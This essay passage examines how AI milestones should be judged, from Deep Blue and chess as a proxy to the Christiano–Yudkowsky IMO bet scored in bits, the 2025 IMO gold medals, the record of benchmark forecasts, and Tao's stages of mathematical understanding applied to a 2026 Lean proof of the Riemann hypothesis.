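An editorial by Moshe Vardi in Communications of the ACM mentioned both McCarthy's complaint about the AI effect and his coolness towards Deep Blue. These positions are compatible, because McCarthy's complaint was that people stop giving the field credit for ideas once they work, and he thought Deep Blue used computing power in place of the ideas he cared about. He had already raised this objection in a draft paper from May 1989. McCarthy (1989) noted that a machine called Deep Thought had beaten a grandmaster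 with millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster used, and added that chess programming had come to resemble a sport and a business more than a science.

### Chess as a proxy

Researchers used chess as a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for something harder to measure. In 1965 the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the drosophila of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is simple and breeds quickly. What geneticists learn from the fly applies to other animals, and chess was supposed to teach AI researchers about thinking in the same way.

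Ensmenger's history explains why better chess programs taught researchers little about human thought, and why their methods did not carry over well to other problems. Chess had a written notation, a large literature, numerical ratings and regular tournaments, so programmers could easily measure their progress. Minimax was simple to program and improved with every faster computer. After a minimax program won the first American computer championships in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely gave up more selective methods. Yet studies of human players suggested that they rarely looked more than a move or two ahead and relied instead on recognising patterns.

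In McCarthy's version of the comparison, it was as if geneticists had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

This history offers a strong defence of the critics. Before 1997, only people were known to play championship chess, and they could also do many other things, so it was reasonable to expect the same of a machine that played as well. Deep Blue showed that a system could win at chess and do nothing else. People who then thought less of chess as a test were learning from the result, like the observer in the previous section's worked example.

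Lanier's *Why the Deep Blues?* gives one reason chess had seemed a better proxy than it was. Chess fascinates people because they are bad at it. To a computer scientist, understanding a sentence seems much harder than playing chess, but people find it so ordinary that they don't hold tournaments for it. Researchers who choose tests by what impresses people may therefore choose the wrong ones.

Hofstadter openly revised his view and explained why. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," Ensmenger quotes him as saying. "Now, I realize it doesn't." Ensmenger presents this as a response to Deep Blue's 1997 victory, but his source dates from 1996, when Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov and lost the match. Hofstadter added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, since one can bypass deep thinking in chess just as one can fly without flapping wings.

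The lesson of Deep Blue was about one way of playing chess, and a different kind of machine could make the game informative again. *Chess, a Drosophila of reasoning*, a later *Science* editorial by Kasparov, revived Kronrod's comparison in its title. By then machine-learning systems were playing chess, and Kasparov described a model that others might copy in any field where a computer can generate its own knowledge.

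### Telling a fair revision from an excuse

Learning from a result means being willing to learn from the opposite result too. A critic who took Kasparov's victory in 1996 as evidence that machines cannot think, and then said in 1997 that chess has nothing to do with thinking, would be counting only the evidence they liked. If chess was a poor test, the machine's defeat in 1996 showed little either.

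Few critics show so clearly that they have raised the bar, but their records still contain clues. A criterion that a critic stated before the machine succeeded cannot have been invented to dismiss that success. The lack of an earlier statement proves less, since some people only start thinking about a test when a machine passes it, and others, like Hofstadter, have good reason to change their minds.

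A critic should also be able to name a result that would count. Broussard's demand for consciousness does not meet this requirement, because no game of Go could satisfy it. Even a published definition may be too vague. Scientific American reported that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed on 28 October 2025 to have a panel of experts verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached artificial general intelligence. OpenAI's charter defines this as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". The definition is on record before the claim, but the panel would still have to decide which work to count and how to measure it.

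Finally, the critic should apply the same standard to people. The objection that a machine is unintelligent because its smallest steps are mindless would also rule out every human brain. The objection that a machine is too narrow can be applied to people, because a person who could play chess but do nothing else would also seem to lack something. The same standard can still lead to different verdicts, because skill at chess shows an ability to learn in a person but, as Chollet pointed out, not necessarily in a machine.

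McCarthy does well on all three counts. His objection to heavy computation was on record eight years before Deep Blue's victory. He proposed a better test, a tournament that would severely limit computation, perhaps to one second per move on identical personal computers. And he judged programs by whether they used mechanisms he saw in human players.

A weak point in his comparison with people is that it depends on how work is counted. Deep Blue examined about 100 million times as many chess positions as Kasparov. But McDermott pointed out that a brain has billions of neurons, each performing hundreds of tiny operations a second. That makes hundreds of billions of operations a second, and by that count it is not clear that the machine did more work.

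OpenAI's GPT-4.5 decisively passed the Turing test in 2025, according to Scientific American, but the news attracted little attention. Deni Ellis Béchard, who wrote the article, took this as a sign that the goalposts had moved. A friend of his suggested judging today's systems as people in 1995 would have, and thought that most would have called them humanlike. This helps reveal when a standard has changed without anyone saying so. But many people in 1995 also thought that a chess champion needed broad intelligence, and there is no reason to keep a standard that was mistaken.

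One objection to GPT-4.5's pass in 2025 dates from 1981, when Block argued that stored replies do not show intelligence. He also said what he would accept instead, and he judged a person by the same standard. A critic who discounted the pass on his grounds was therefore not raising the bar, but would still need evidence that GPT-4.5 worked by retrieval.

James Bridle's essay *The Stupidity of AI*, published in *The Guardian* in March 2023, is harder to defend on this point. Krašovec quotes Bridle as placing Go with chess in a "narrow domain of puzzles", in contrast to imagination and creativity. The remark came seven years after AlphaGo's victory. Krašovec cites no earlier statement in which Bridle rated Go differently, so the charge that Bridle changed the standard remains unproved. But the contrast does not specify what achievement would show imagination in a machine, or make clear whether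 Lee Sedol used imagination when he played Go against AlphaGo.

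## The view that a milestone matters as far as it surprises forecasters

Arguments about whether critics have raised their standards are often hard to settle because nobody recorded what the critics believed beforehand. A forecast with a probability provides that record. Some observers also use forecasts to rate the milestone itself. In their view, the less likely informed people thought a result was, the more significant it is.

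Information theory measures surprise in bits. If someone gave an event the probability *p*, its surprise to them is log₂(1/*p*) bits. A fair coin that lands heads carries 1 bit of surprise. An event with a probability of 1/8 carries 3 bits, as much as three heads in a row. An event that someone thought certain carries none.

### The bet between Christiano and Yudkowsky

In late 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers known for their work on the risks of advanced AI, debated how AI would develop. Christiano expected fairly continuous progress, while Yudkowsky thought sudden jumps more likely. They disagreed about what existing results implied. In a conversation on 3 November, Yudkowsky brought up EfficientZero, a program that had reportedly learned to play Atari video games. He thought that, if the report was true, it was "straight-up falsifying" Christiano's view of modern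 AI.

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a future event on which their predictions clearly differed. Yudkowsky named several that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as somebody spending $10 trillion to train one AI model, but none could be checked soon. They eventually chose the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Christiano (2022) set out the terms that February in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the International Mathematical Olympiad would win gold there in at least one of the years 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16%, and Christiano decided to score him as if he had said exactly 16%. They staked their credit as forecasters rather than money.

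Christiano had competed at the IMO, and at first he thought gold by 2025 was out of reach. He raised his estimate within a week, after looking up old problems and the points needed for medals, although AI had not improved in the meantime. He later described this as a classic case of overestimating the difficulty of tasks in one's own field.

He also wrote down how losing would change his views. Gold would raise his probability of transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake the economy) by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. It would raise his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in what AI can do, from 30% to 50%. It would also be some evidence that he was overconfident in general, as implied by Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict.

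Christiano had never worked on theorem proving, and the field had almost no trend to extrapolate, so losing the bet would not discredit the extrapolation of trends. Few people had invested in the field, so a jump there would not refute his belief that progress is continuous in crowded fields. He also thought the bet had little bearing on deep facts about intelligence, since he and Yudkowsky were both optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. A silver or bronze medal, which he gave a roughly 20% chance, would change none of his views.

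### Scoring the bet in bits

The score compares the probabilities that the two forecasters gave to the actual outcome. If an AI won gold, which Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance and Christiano 8%, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8), or 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about 1/8 of a bit, because he gave that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky gave it 84%. Christiano stood to gain less because both men thought that failure was likely.

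Suppose an observer trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally at the start and took the score at face value. After a gold, the observer would trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano, a split of 67 to 33. After four years without a gold, the split would be 52 to 48 in Christiano's favour. Bits from independent bets add up, so three wins like Yudkowsky's would make the ratio 8 to 1.

A single bet was unlikely to settle much. By his own probabilities, Yudkowsky could expect to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits. The same calculation for Christiano gives about 0.04. Christiano called such updates slow going and wished they had more bets.

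He at first proposed the doubling of trust as a rule, but withdrew it after a reader objected that it was far too strong. The bet tested a few hours' thought by each man, and someone could be wrong about olympiad problems but right about AI.

### How far a surprise can change a belief

Christiano's figures for 2040 show how surprise is related to evidence. His beliefs in 2022 can be represented by 1,000 possible worlds. Transformative AI arrives by 2040 in 250 of them. An AI wins gold in 80, and transformative AI arrives by 2040 in 32 of those 80, which matches his figure of 40% after a gold. He was therefore treating gold as twice as likely in worlds where transformative AI arrives by 2040 (32 out of 250, or 12.8%) as in the others (48 out of 750, or 6.4%). If no AI won gold, transformative AI would arrive by 2040 in 218 of the remaining 920 worlds, so his probability would fall only from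 25% to 24%.

If he had thought gold equally likely in both kinds of world, it would still have surprised him by 3.6 bits, but it would have given him no reason to change his forecast for 2040. Similarly, any particular set of lottery numbers is extremely unlikely, but people don't change their other beliefs when it is drawn.

Now suppose he had given gold a 90% probability. It would occur in 900 of the 1,000 worlds. Even if these included all 250 worlds with transformative AI, the probability of transformative AI could rise only to 250 out of 900, or 28%. The surprise view is right that an expected event can't raise a belief very far. But surprise sets only an upper limit on the increase, and the ratio of the two chances determines how close a result comes to that limit.

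### Why medals are less reliable for machines

Christiano was more confident that an AI would fail to solve the hardest problem in each contest, and gave it only a 4% chance of solving one in any of the four years. Human contestants who can solve the hardest problem are mostly the ones who win gold. He thought this link would be weaker for machines, so he put the chance of an AI winning gold at 8%.

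Problems 1 and 4 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are often nearly mechanical, and some others can be solved by brute force. In some years, four complete solutions are enough for gold. A machine that competed every year for four years might therefore need only one set of problems that happened to suit it. A reader who had served on the jury of another olympiad gave the 2015 IMO as an example. Its five easiest problems included two in geometry that a computer could turn into equations and two of other types that suit machines. A specialised program might have scored 35 points without being close to solving the remaining problem.

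The reader explained that juries allow problems that can be solved by many hours of routine calculation, because contestants don't have that much time. A computer can do the calculation quickly. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities* (2025) called medals "a fickle metric" because the points needed for gold depend only on how people score, and people and machines find different problems difficult.

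Christiano's rule for choosing the hardest problem was to take problem 6 unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case he would take problem 3. The second exception mattered in 2024, when Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problem 6, which was algebra, but failed to solve problem 3, which was combinatorics.

### The gold medals of July 2025

On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). It scored 35 points out of 42, exactly enough for gold. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) collects the team's statements. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in prose. Three former IMO medallists graded each proof independently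 and then agreed on the score.

Alexander Wei, one of the researchers, said the team had not used a "narrow, task-specific methodology". He credited general-purpose reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers, and more test-time compute. His colleague Noam Brown said that researchers had spent years getting earlier systems to master a single game, such as Go or poker. Brown also said the result had surprised many people inside OpenAI.

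Two days later, Google DeepMind announced the same score, for the same five problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025) stressed in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that their model, too, had worked in ordinary language and within the contest's time limit. The IMO's coordinators graded its proofs but did not examine the system. Google had prepared the model partly for the contest, by training it further on theorem-proving data and giving it a collection of good solutions and general tips on IMO problems.

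In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a play-money prediction market, Christiano had explained shortly before the contest how he would judge the bet. He would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible, but the company could not make a hundred attempts and report the best. He also wrote that progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

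The market rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement and later paid out. Christiano confirmed the result, and Yudkowsky won his bit. Neither company's model solved problem 6, the hardest under Christiano's rule, so Christiano's 4% forecast held up. Yudkowsky had given no figure for that problem, so neither man gained anything from it. By then, one reader had remarked that they had lost track of which views of AI had produced the disagreement.

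### Epoch AI's case that the medals taught little

Greg Burnham was less impressed. In *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), published by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, he argued that the contest was a poor test because of the problems it happened to contain. He used difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the United States team. On Chen's scale, 30 is medium-hard, 40 is hard and 50 is "brutal".

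| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | How the AI models did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | Solved, with a lot of algebra in place of one insight |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved by a long grind |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved by the obvious route |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved by the obvious route |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved by the obvious route |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Not solved |

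An IMO paper usually has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. The 2025 paper instead had five problems with difficulty ratings of 25 or less and one rated 50. Since 2000, only one other paper had had at least five problems rated 25 or less, and only two others had included a 50. The 2025 paper could therefore show that a system's ability lay somewhere between medium and brutal, but not where in that range.

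Earlier systems had reached the lower end of that range. In May 2025 Google announced that a version of Gemini had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national olympiad. The year before, AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40. Researchers at MathArena, a project that tests models on new contest problems, tried the 2025 IMO on models already on sale. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved problem 3 in at least one of four attempts and earned a good part of the marks on problems 4 and 5. Each attempt took extra computation, because the model wrote 32 solutions and chose one by comparing them in pairs.

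Burnham then read the gold-medal proofs for signs of creativity. Problem 1 is about sets of lines that pass through every point of a triangular grid. A person can see that, in any large enough grid, one of the lines must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves the same problem with a smaller triangle, and so on down to a case small enough to check. Chen made the reduction in a sentence, whereas the models needed paragraphs of algebra. Problem 3, the hardest the models solved, gives a condition that holds for all whole numbers. Trying prime numbers in that condition leads to the solution, and the models did this much as people do.

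Burnham conceded that the medals showed reliability. Each model could submit only one answer per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. The models had evidently learned to meet mathematicians' standard for prose proofs, which might help with other work that experts but not computers can judge.

OpenAI's model gave no answer to problem 6, the problem it could not solve, and the team saw this as a similar advance. Wei told Scientific American that a model "knowing what it doesn't know" had been one of the early signs of progress.

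Burnham's pre-contest forecasts are a good test of the surprise view. He gave only a 5% chance that a language model would either produce a creative solution or solve problem 3 or 6. Two models then solved problem 3. The event carried 4.3 bits of surprise, yet he concluded that he had learned little from it. Problem 3 is normally one of the two hardest, but this one was unusually easy, so his surprise was largely due to the exam paper rather than the models.

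His verdict was not entirely consistent with what he had written earlier. He had warned that gold might mean little and that people would need to look at the individual problems, but he had also written that solving problem 3 or 6 would be at least "a leap forward" in writing proofs. Afterwards, he described the progress as incremental. The difficulty ratings are a reasonable basis for the change, because Chen based them on the problems and not on which ones the machines had solved.

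### The record on benchmark forecasts

Forecasts of benchmark scores avoid some of this trouble, because the questions stay the same from year to year. Jacob Steinhardt's research group at Berkeley commissioned such forecasts in August 2021. Its MATH benchmark consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best model at the time solved 6.9% of them. Professional forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. *AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the actual result was 50.3%. The forecasters had not expected a model to pass 50% until 2025. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, they expected 57% and the result was 68%.

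Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters were bad at their job. He had paid a second group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for a separate forecast because it had a good record and was interested in AI. The score reached in 2022 was around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026. Steinhardt had also been surprised by how optimistic the first forecasters were. Alexander Wei, then his doctoral student, thought everyone else was too optimistic and had predicted 30% on MATH by July 2025, the month in which Wei announced OpenAI's gold medal.

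Chance also contributed to the size of the surprise. The 50.3% result appeared on the day the forecasts came due, and if it had appeared a day later, the forecasters' error would have been much smaller.

A year later, progress on the same benchmark was hardly a surprise. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that Steinhardt registered his own forecasts in July 2022. The true score on MATH fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast and the score on MMLU at the 66th, both fairly near the middle.

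The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger comparison in 2022, with 169 participants, including experts in the subjects of the questions and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on questions of many kinds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given a 2.3% probability to an AI reaching IMO gold by 2025, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred, and experts 24.6%.

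Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts were more accurate than the superforecasters on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Accuracy on these short-term questions also had almost no correlation with participants' beliefs about long-term risks, so being unsurprised by the IMO result does not show that someone's view of the next 75 years is right.

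### Progress that was slower than forecast

One benchmark in Steinhardt's contest tested image-recognition systems on pictures slightly altered to mislead them. Systems improved on it somewhat more slowly than the forecasters expected, but beat the forecasts on the other three.

A later survey had more mixed results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analysed the answers of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. These are their median forecasts for the best scores by the end of 2025, with starting scores in brackets from OpenAI's o3, which the organisers added some weeks after the survey opened.

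| Benchmark | Starting score | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 55% (72%) | 88% | 81% |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 41% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |

Some respondents reasoned that developers would work especially hard on SWE-bench Verified, and that scores usually climb quickly towards the maximum once they pass the halfway mark. Both arguments were sensible, but progress was slower than they expected. On Cybench, many thought that companies would be reluctant to report high scores because these would suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks. Respondents also overestimated public worry about technology. They predicted that 2% of Americans would call it the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

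The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, has been surprised by both slower and faster progress than it expected. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had AI taking over programming and AI research in 2027. By January 2026 the group did not expect AI to program fully on its own until the early 2030s, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026). The group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, said things seemed to be going somewhat more slowly than in the scenario. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate for automated programming from late 2029 back to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, changed little in August.

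Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision to their forecasts in November. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, and guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the forecasters calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

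Under their model, this was a surprise of more than 4.6 bits, but METR's figure was an estimate with a wide range. METR would not have been surprised by any total speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, and a value near the bottom would have surprised the forecasters far less. The forecasters also took the miss as a sign that something was wrong with their model, though they could not establish what. Their revised forecast returned to roughly the date in their original scenario. A reader who had believed *AI 2027* all along would have been much less surprised by the news than they were.

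### Whose surprise counts

If a milestone's significance is proportional to how much it surprises forecasters, the same event can be more significant for one forecaster than for another. The IMO gold carried 5.4 bits of surprise for the superforecasters of 2022, 3.6 for Christiano and 2.6 for Yudkowsky. Expectations differed even more for Deep Blue's victory in 1997, which came thirty years later than Herbert Simon had forecast in 1957 and many years earlier than Drew McDermott had told his students to expect in 1996.

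Counting only the surprise of informed people helps only a little, because they disagree too. In *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), an online discussion, one participant wrote that the headline result had obviously been coming and was no news to anyone who had paid attention. Another replied that the prediction market had stood at about 40% just before the announcement. It had fallen over the year from near 85%. The first participant had backed their view earlier by buying into the market at what they remembered as about 20%.

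The dispute was partly about which event to count. Many forecasts asked only whether some AI would win gold. Burnham gave a specialised system like AlphaProof a 70% chance of doing so in 2025, but thought it would mostly grind out its answers and teach observers little. He expected much less of general language models writing in prose; his central guess was that the best would solve three problems. The announcement was therefore close to what he expected from AI of any kind, but far from what he expected from a general language model.

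Much of the surprise in a milestone can also come before the milestone is reached, so judging it by the reaction on the day can miss most of what people had already learned. Someone who agreed with Christiano's 8% in 2022 and had moved to the market's 40% by July 2025 would have absorbed 2.3 of the gold medal's 3.6 bits of surprise before the contest began, through earlier results such as the silver-medal score of 2024. The announcement would have added only the remaining 1.3 bits.

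It is hard to tell whether a forecaster was surprised if the forecast did not include a probability. The mathematician Daniel Litt, whom Willison (2025) quotes, called the 2025 gold immensely impressive but said an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" clearly on the horizon. Sixteen months later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge released the proof he had found with Claude. Litt had also said that the remaining obstacles might soon be overcome, so his statement is compatible with almost any probability.

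### Results that everybody expected

The FrontierMath forecast was wrong by less than one percentage point, so on the surprise view the result hardly counts. Yet the best score on very hard mathematics problems rose from 2% to 41% within about a year, which is an enormous change even though forecasters expected it. Similarly, a vaccine still prevents disease when doctors were confident before the final trial that it would work.

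The surprise view is best understood as a view about how much people learn from a milestone, not how much the new ability is worth. An unexpected result can show that someone's understanding of AI was wrong, while an expected one mostly confirms what they already believed.

Forecasters can record a judgement about that too, as Christiano did when he wrote down what gold would make him believe. In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters to suppose that AI had matched top human researchers on various AI research tasks by 2027. They then estimated the probability that AI progress would become more than three times as fast. A forecaster can give a high probability even if they think that research milestone is nearly certain and would not be surprised by it.

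## The view that a milestone matters for what it changes

Some observers judge a milestone by its consequences, regardless of how much it surprised forecasters. Some of these observers look for changes in the economy and daily life. Others, many of them mathematicians, ask whether people understand more than they did before.

### Narayanan and Kapoor on adoption

In May 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the practical case for this view in *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil. They wrote about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which some commentators thought OpenAI's model o3 had just reached, but much of their reasoning applies to any announced AI milestone.

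Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted AGI with the atomic bomb. A working bomb was a sensible milestone for the Manhattan Project because an explosion left no doubt that the bomb worked, and its effects were immediate. The bomb helped to end a war and changed relations between states for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the arrival of AGI to be neither unmistakable nor immediate in its effects.

Their main reason is that a technology affects the economy only when people adopt it. Somebody has to build a useful product around a new model, workers have to learn to use it, companies have to reorganise, and laws and customs have to allow it. This took decades for electricity, computing and the internet. Even in the Industrial Revolution, growth averaged less than 3% a year, but it was remarkable for how long it lasted. No single year of 2% growth looks like a turning point, but after fifty years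 of it an economy is 2.7 times as large.

The slowest step also limits the gain from speeding up the others. Suppose a new drug needs two years of laboratory work and eight years of trials and approval. An AI that did the laboratory work in a day would cut the total from ten years to about eight, and an even better AI could hardly cut it further. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that steam power alone was not enough for an industrial revolution, since the Roman Empire had it and did not industrialize.

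They also denied that there is any threshold to cross. They found faults in defining AGI by its effects, by its inner workings and by its behaviour in tests. OpenAI's definition, which requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, describes the state of the world rather than a system, so no laboratory could test for it. Medical researchers, for instance, run trials on people, and society may refuse to let an AI do that however able it is. Inner workings are hard to observe, and developers can raise test scores without making a system more useful. People can therefore tell only in retrospect whether a system was a turning point.

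Narayanan and Kapoor distinguished a system's capability, or what it can do, from its power, or what its surroundings allow it to change. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had defined "powerful AI" partly by abilities, such as proving unsolved theorems, and partly by permissions, such as ordering materials and directing experiments. By late 2026 Claude could prove unsolved theorems. On Narayanan and Kapoor's account, this made it more capable but not more powerful, because power depends on the access people choose to give it.

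The historical evidence for slow adoption is good but covers only a few technologies, none of which could do much of the work needed for its own adoption. A model that writes software can build some of the missing products, but some of the delay would remain because it cannot pass a law or reorganise a hospital by itself. The argument is also about the speed of the effects more than their eventual size, so a milestone that changes nothing this year could still lead to very large changes later. Narayanan and Kapoor allowed that AI might one day raise growth to 10% a year, though they saw no clear reason to expect it.

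### Understanding as the aim of mathematics

Few theorems would count as milestones by a purely economic standard, but many mathematicians use another standard. Harris (2026), in *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI*, called expanding human understanding the primary goal of mathematics and reported a worry that publicity about AI gives a distorted picture of the subject.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) developed this view in detail. Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, asked readers to assume that AI would soon be able to do a reasonable share of research tasks. He then asked what mathematicians want from research.

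Mathematicians want several things, including solved problems, new theories, trained students and a growing body of shared knowledge. In the past, progress on one usually brought progress on the others. Someone who solved a hard problem often had to invent a technique, which other people learned, taught and applied elsewhere. Mathematicians could therefore use solved problems as a proxy for the other things they valued.

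Tao thought AI could break this link, and cited Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Language models produce output that looks satisfactory, which makes them good at meeting a measure without achieving what it stands for. AI companies also have financial reasons to pursue results that are easy to advertise. McCarthy saw a similar danger in computer chess, where programmers kept winning games but learned little about thought.

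Tao then expanded the goal of solving problems into five stages. The first three are finding a proof, verifying it and explaining it clearly. In the fourth, other mathematicians digest and accept the result. In the last, which Tao called canonicalisation, they rework it into its best form and put it in the textbooks. He considered this the slowest and most valuable stage.

The third stage requires more than good prose. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an unusually careful lemma (a minor result used to prove the main one) or an apologetic remark, and these show a reader where to slow down. AI-written proofs often cover trivial steps at length and new ideas too briefly. Tao expected them to improve, but warned that a highly polished proof could make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones.

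The early stages are already cheap. In the second round of First Proof, a challenge with unpublished research questions, at least one AI system gave an acceptable solution to seven of the ten problems. Computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. The later stages depend on volunteers with little time, so Tao expected proofs to pile up faster than people could absorb them.

He suggested, as a rule of thumb, that authors who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk on a result should not publish it, and that a proof no human can explain should count as incomplete even if a computer has verified it. He also wanted mathematicians to give less credit for being first and more for explaining, refereeing and writing textbooks.

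This brings Tao fairly close to Narayanan and Kapoor. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, he pointed out that engineers and physicists learn their mathematics from textbooks, not from the latest papers. The most valuable applications therefore come only with the final stage, much as the economic effects of a new model come only with adoption. *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?* (2026) connects understanding with usefulness differently, arguing that if mathematicians can only advise other fields to rely on ChatGPT, those fields will turn to AI directly.

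### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Three months after Tao's essay, Levent Alpöge released a proof much like the ones Tao had worried about. The Riemann hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates the number of primes below any given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula's estimate is 38,263 too high. The hypothesis states that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some well-understood ones, all lie on one line, which would mean that the formula is never far wrong.

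In 1976 Lowell Schoenfeld showed that, if the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for any number *x* of at least 2,657 is less than √*x* × ln *x* ÷ 8π, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a trillion, that limit is about 1.1 million. For 10¹⁰⁰, which is far beyond anything a computer could count to, the formula would be accurate to about 46 significant digits.

Alpöge published only the 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. Reading them at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* estimated that this was probably more Lean code than humans had ever written.

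Checking the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took about a day. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 files compiled without errors and that the main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers guarded against a proof of the wrong statement by putting Mathlib's existing statement of the hypothesis in a separate file. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. Two of these checkers came with formal proofs that they could not accept a false proof, assuming the usual axioms of set theory.

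The size of the proof is poor evidence of how deep the argument is. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* reported that Claude's prose description of the proof ran to more than a quarter of a million pages, and that Alpöge had held it back as unreadable "slop". He later said that the page count was a joke. According to Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*, he had felt unable to produce anything readable, so he had used the Lean code to make the prose version as long as possible. He also admitted that the code was "full of garbage" and that much of it might prove unnecessary.

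Set against Tao's five stages, the proof had come about this far by late November 2026:

| Stage | What it requires | State of the Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Somebody finds a proof | Complete |
| Verification | Somebody confirms every step | Complete |
| Exposition | Other mathematicians can follow the argument | A draft guide to the methods, but no full readable account |
| Acceptance | They digest the result and use it | Just beginning |
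| Canonicalisation | The result enters the textbooks in its best form | Not begun |

Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo wrote the draft guide, as unwire.hk reported in *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Besides a correct proof, its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians.

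Mathematicians were now certain of the result but still had no explanation for it. Kevin Buzzard, who helped verify the result, told the Hindustan Times that people knew the proof was correct but "we just don't know what the proof is". Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that the object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that the proof did not answer it at all (collected in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

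How much mathematicians will eventually gain from the November proof of the Riemann hypothesis depends on the ideas in it. In March, Tao had told an interviewer that mathematicians value such problems partly because they are fairly sure a solution needs a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The hypothesis was therefore a proxy, as chess had been, in this case for new mathematical ideas. In October, an OpenAI model had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, with a 199-page explanation. Researchers who analysed that proof found many familiar ideas that nobody had managed to combine before. Jonathan Keating of Oxford thought at first glance that the November proof used "completely different ingredients". His colleague James Maynard said it was too early to know whether it was a conceptual breakthrough or a clever use of existing techniques.

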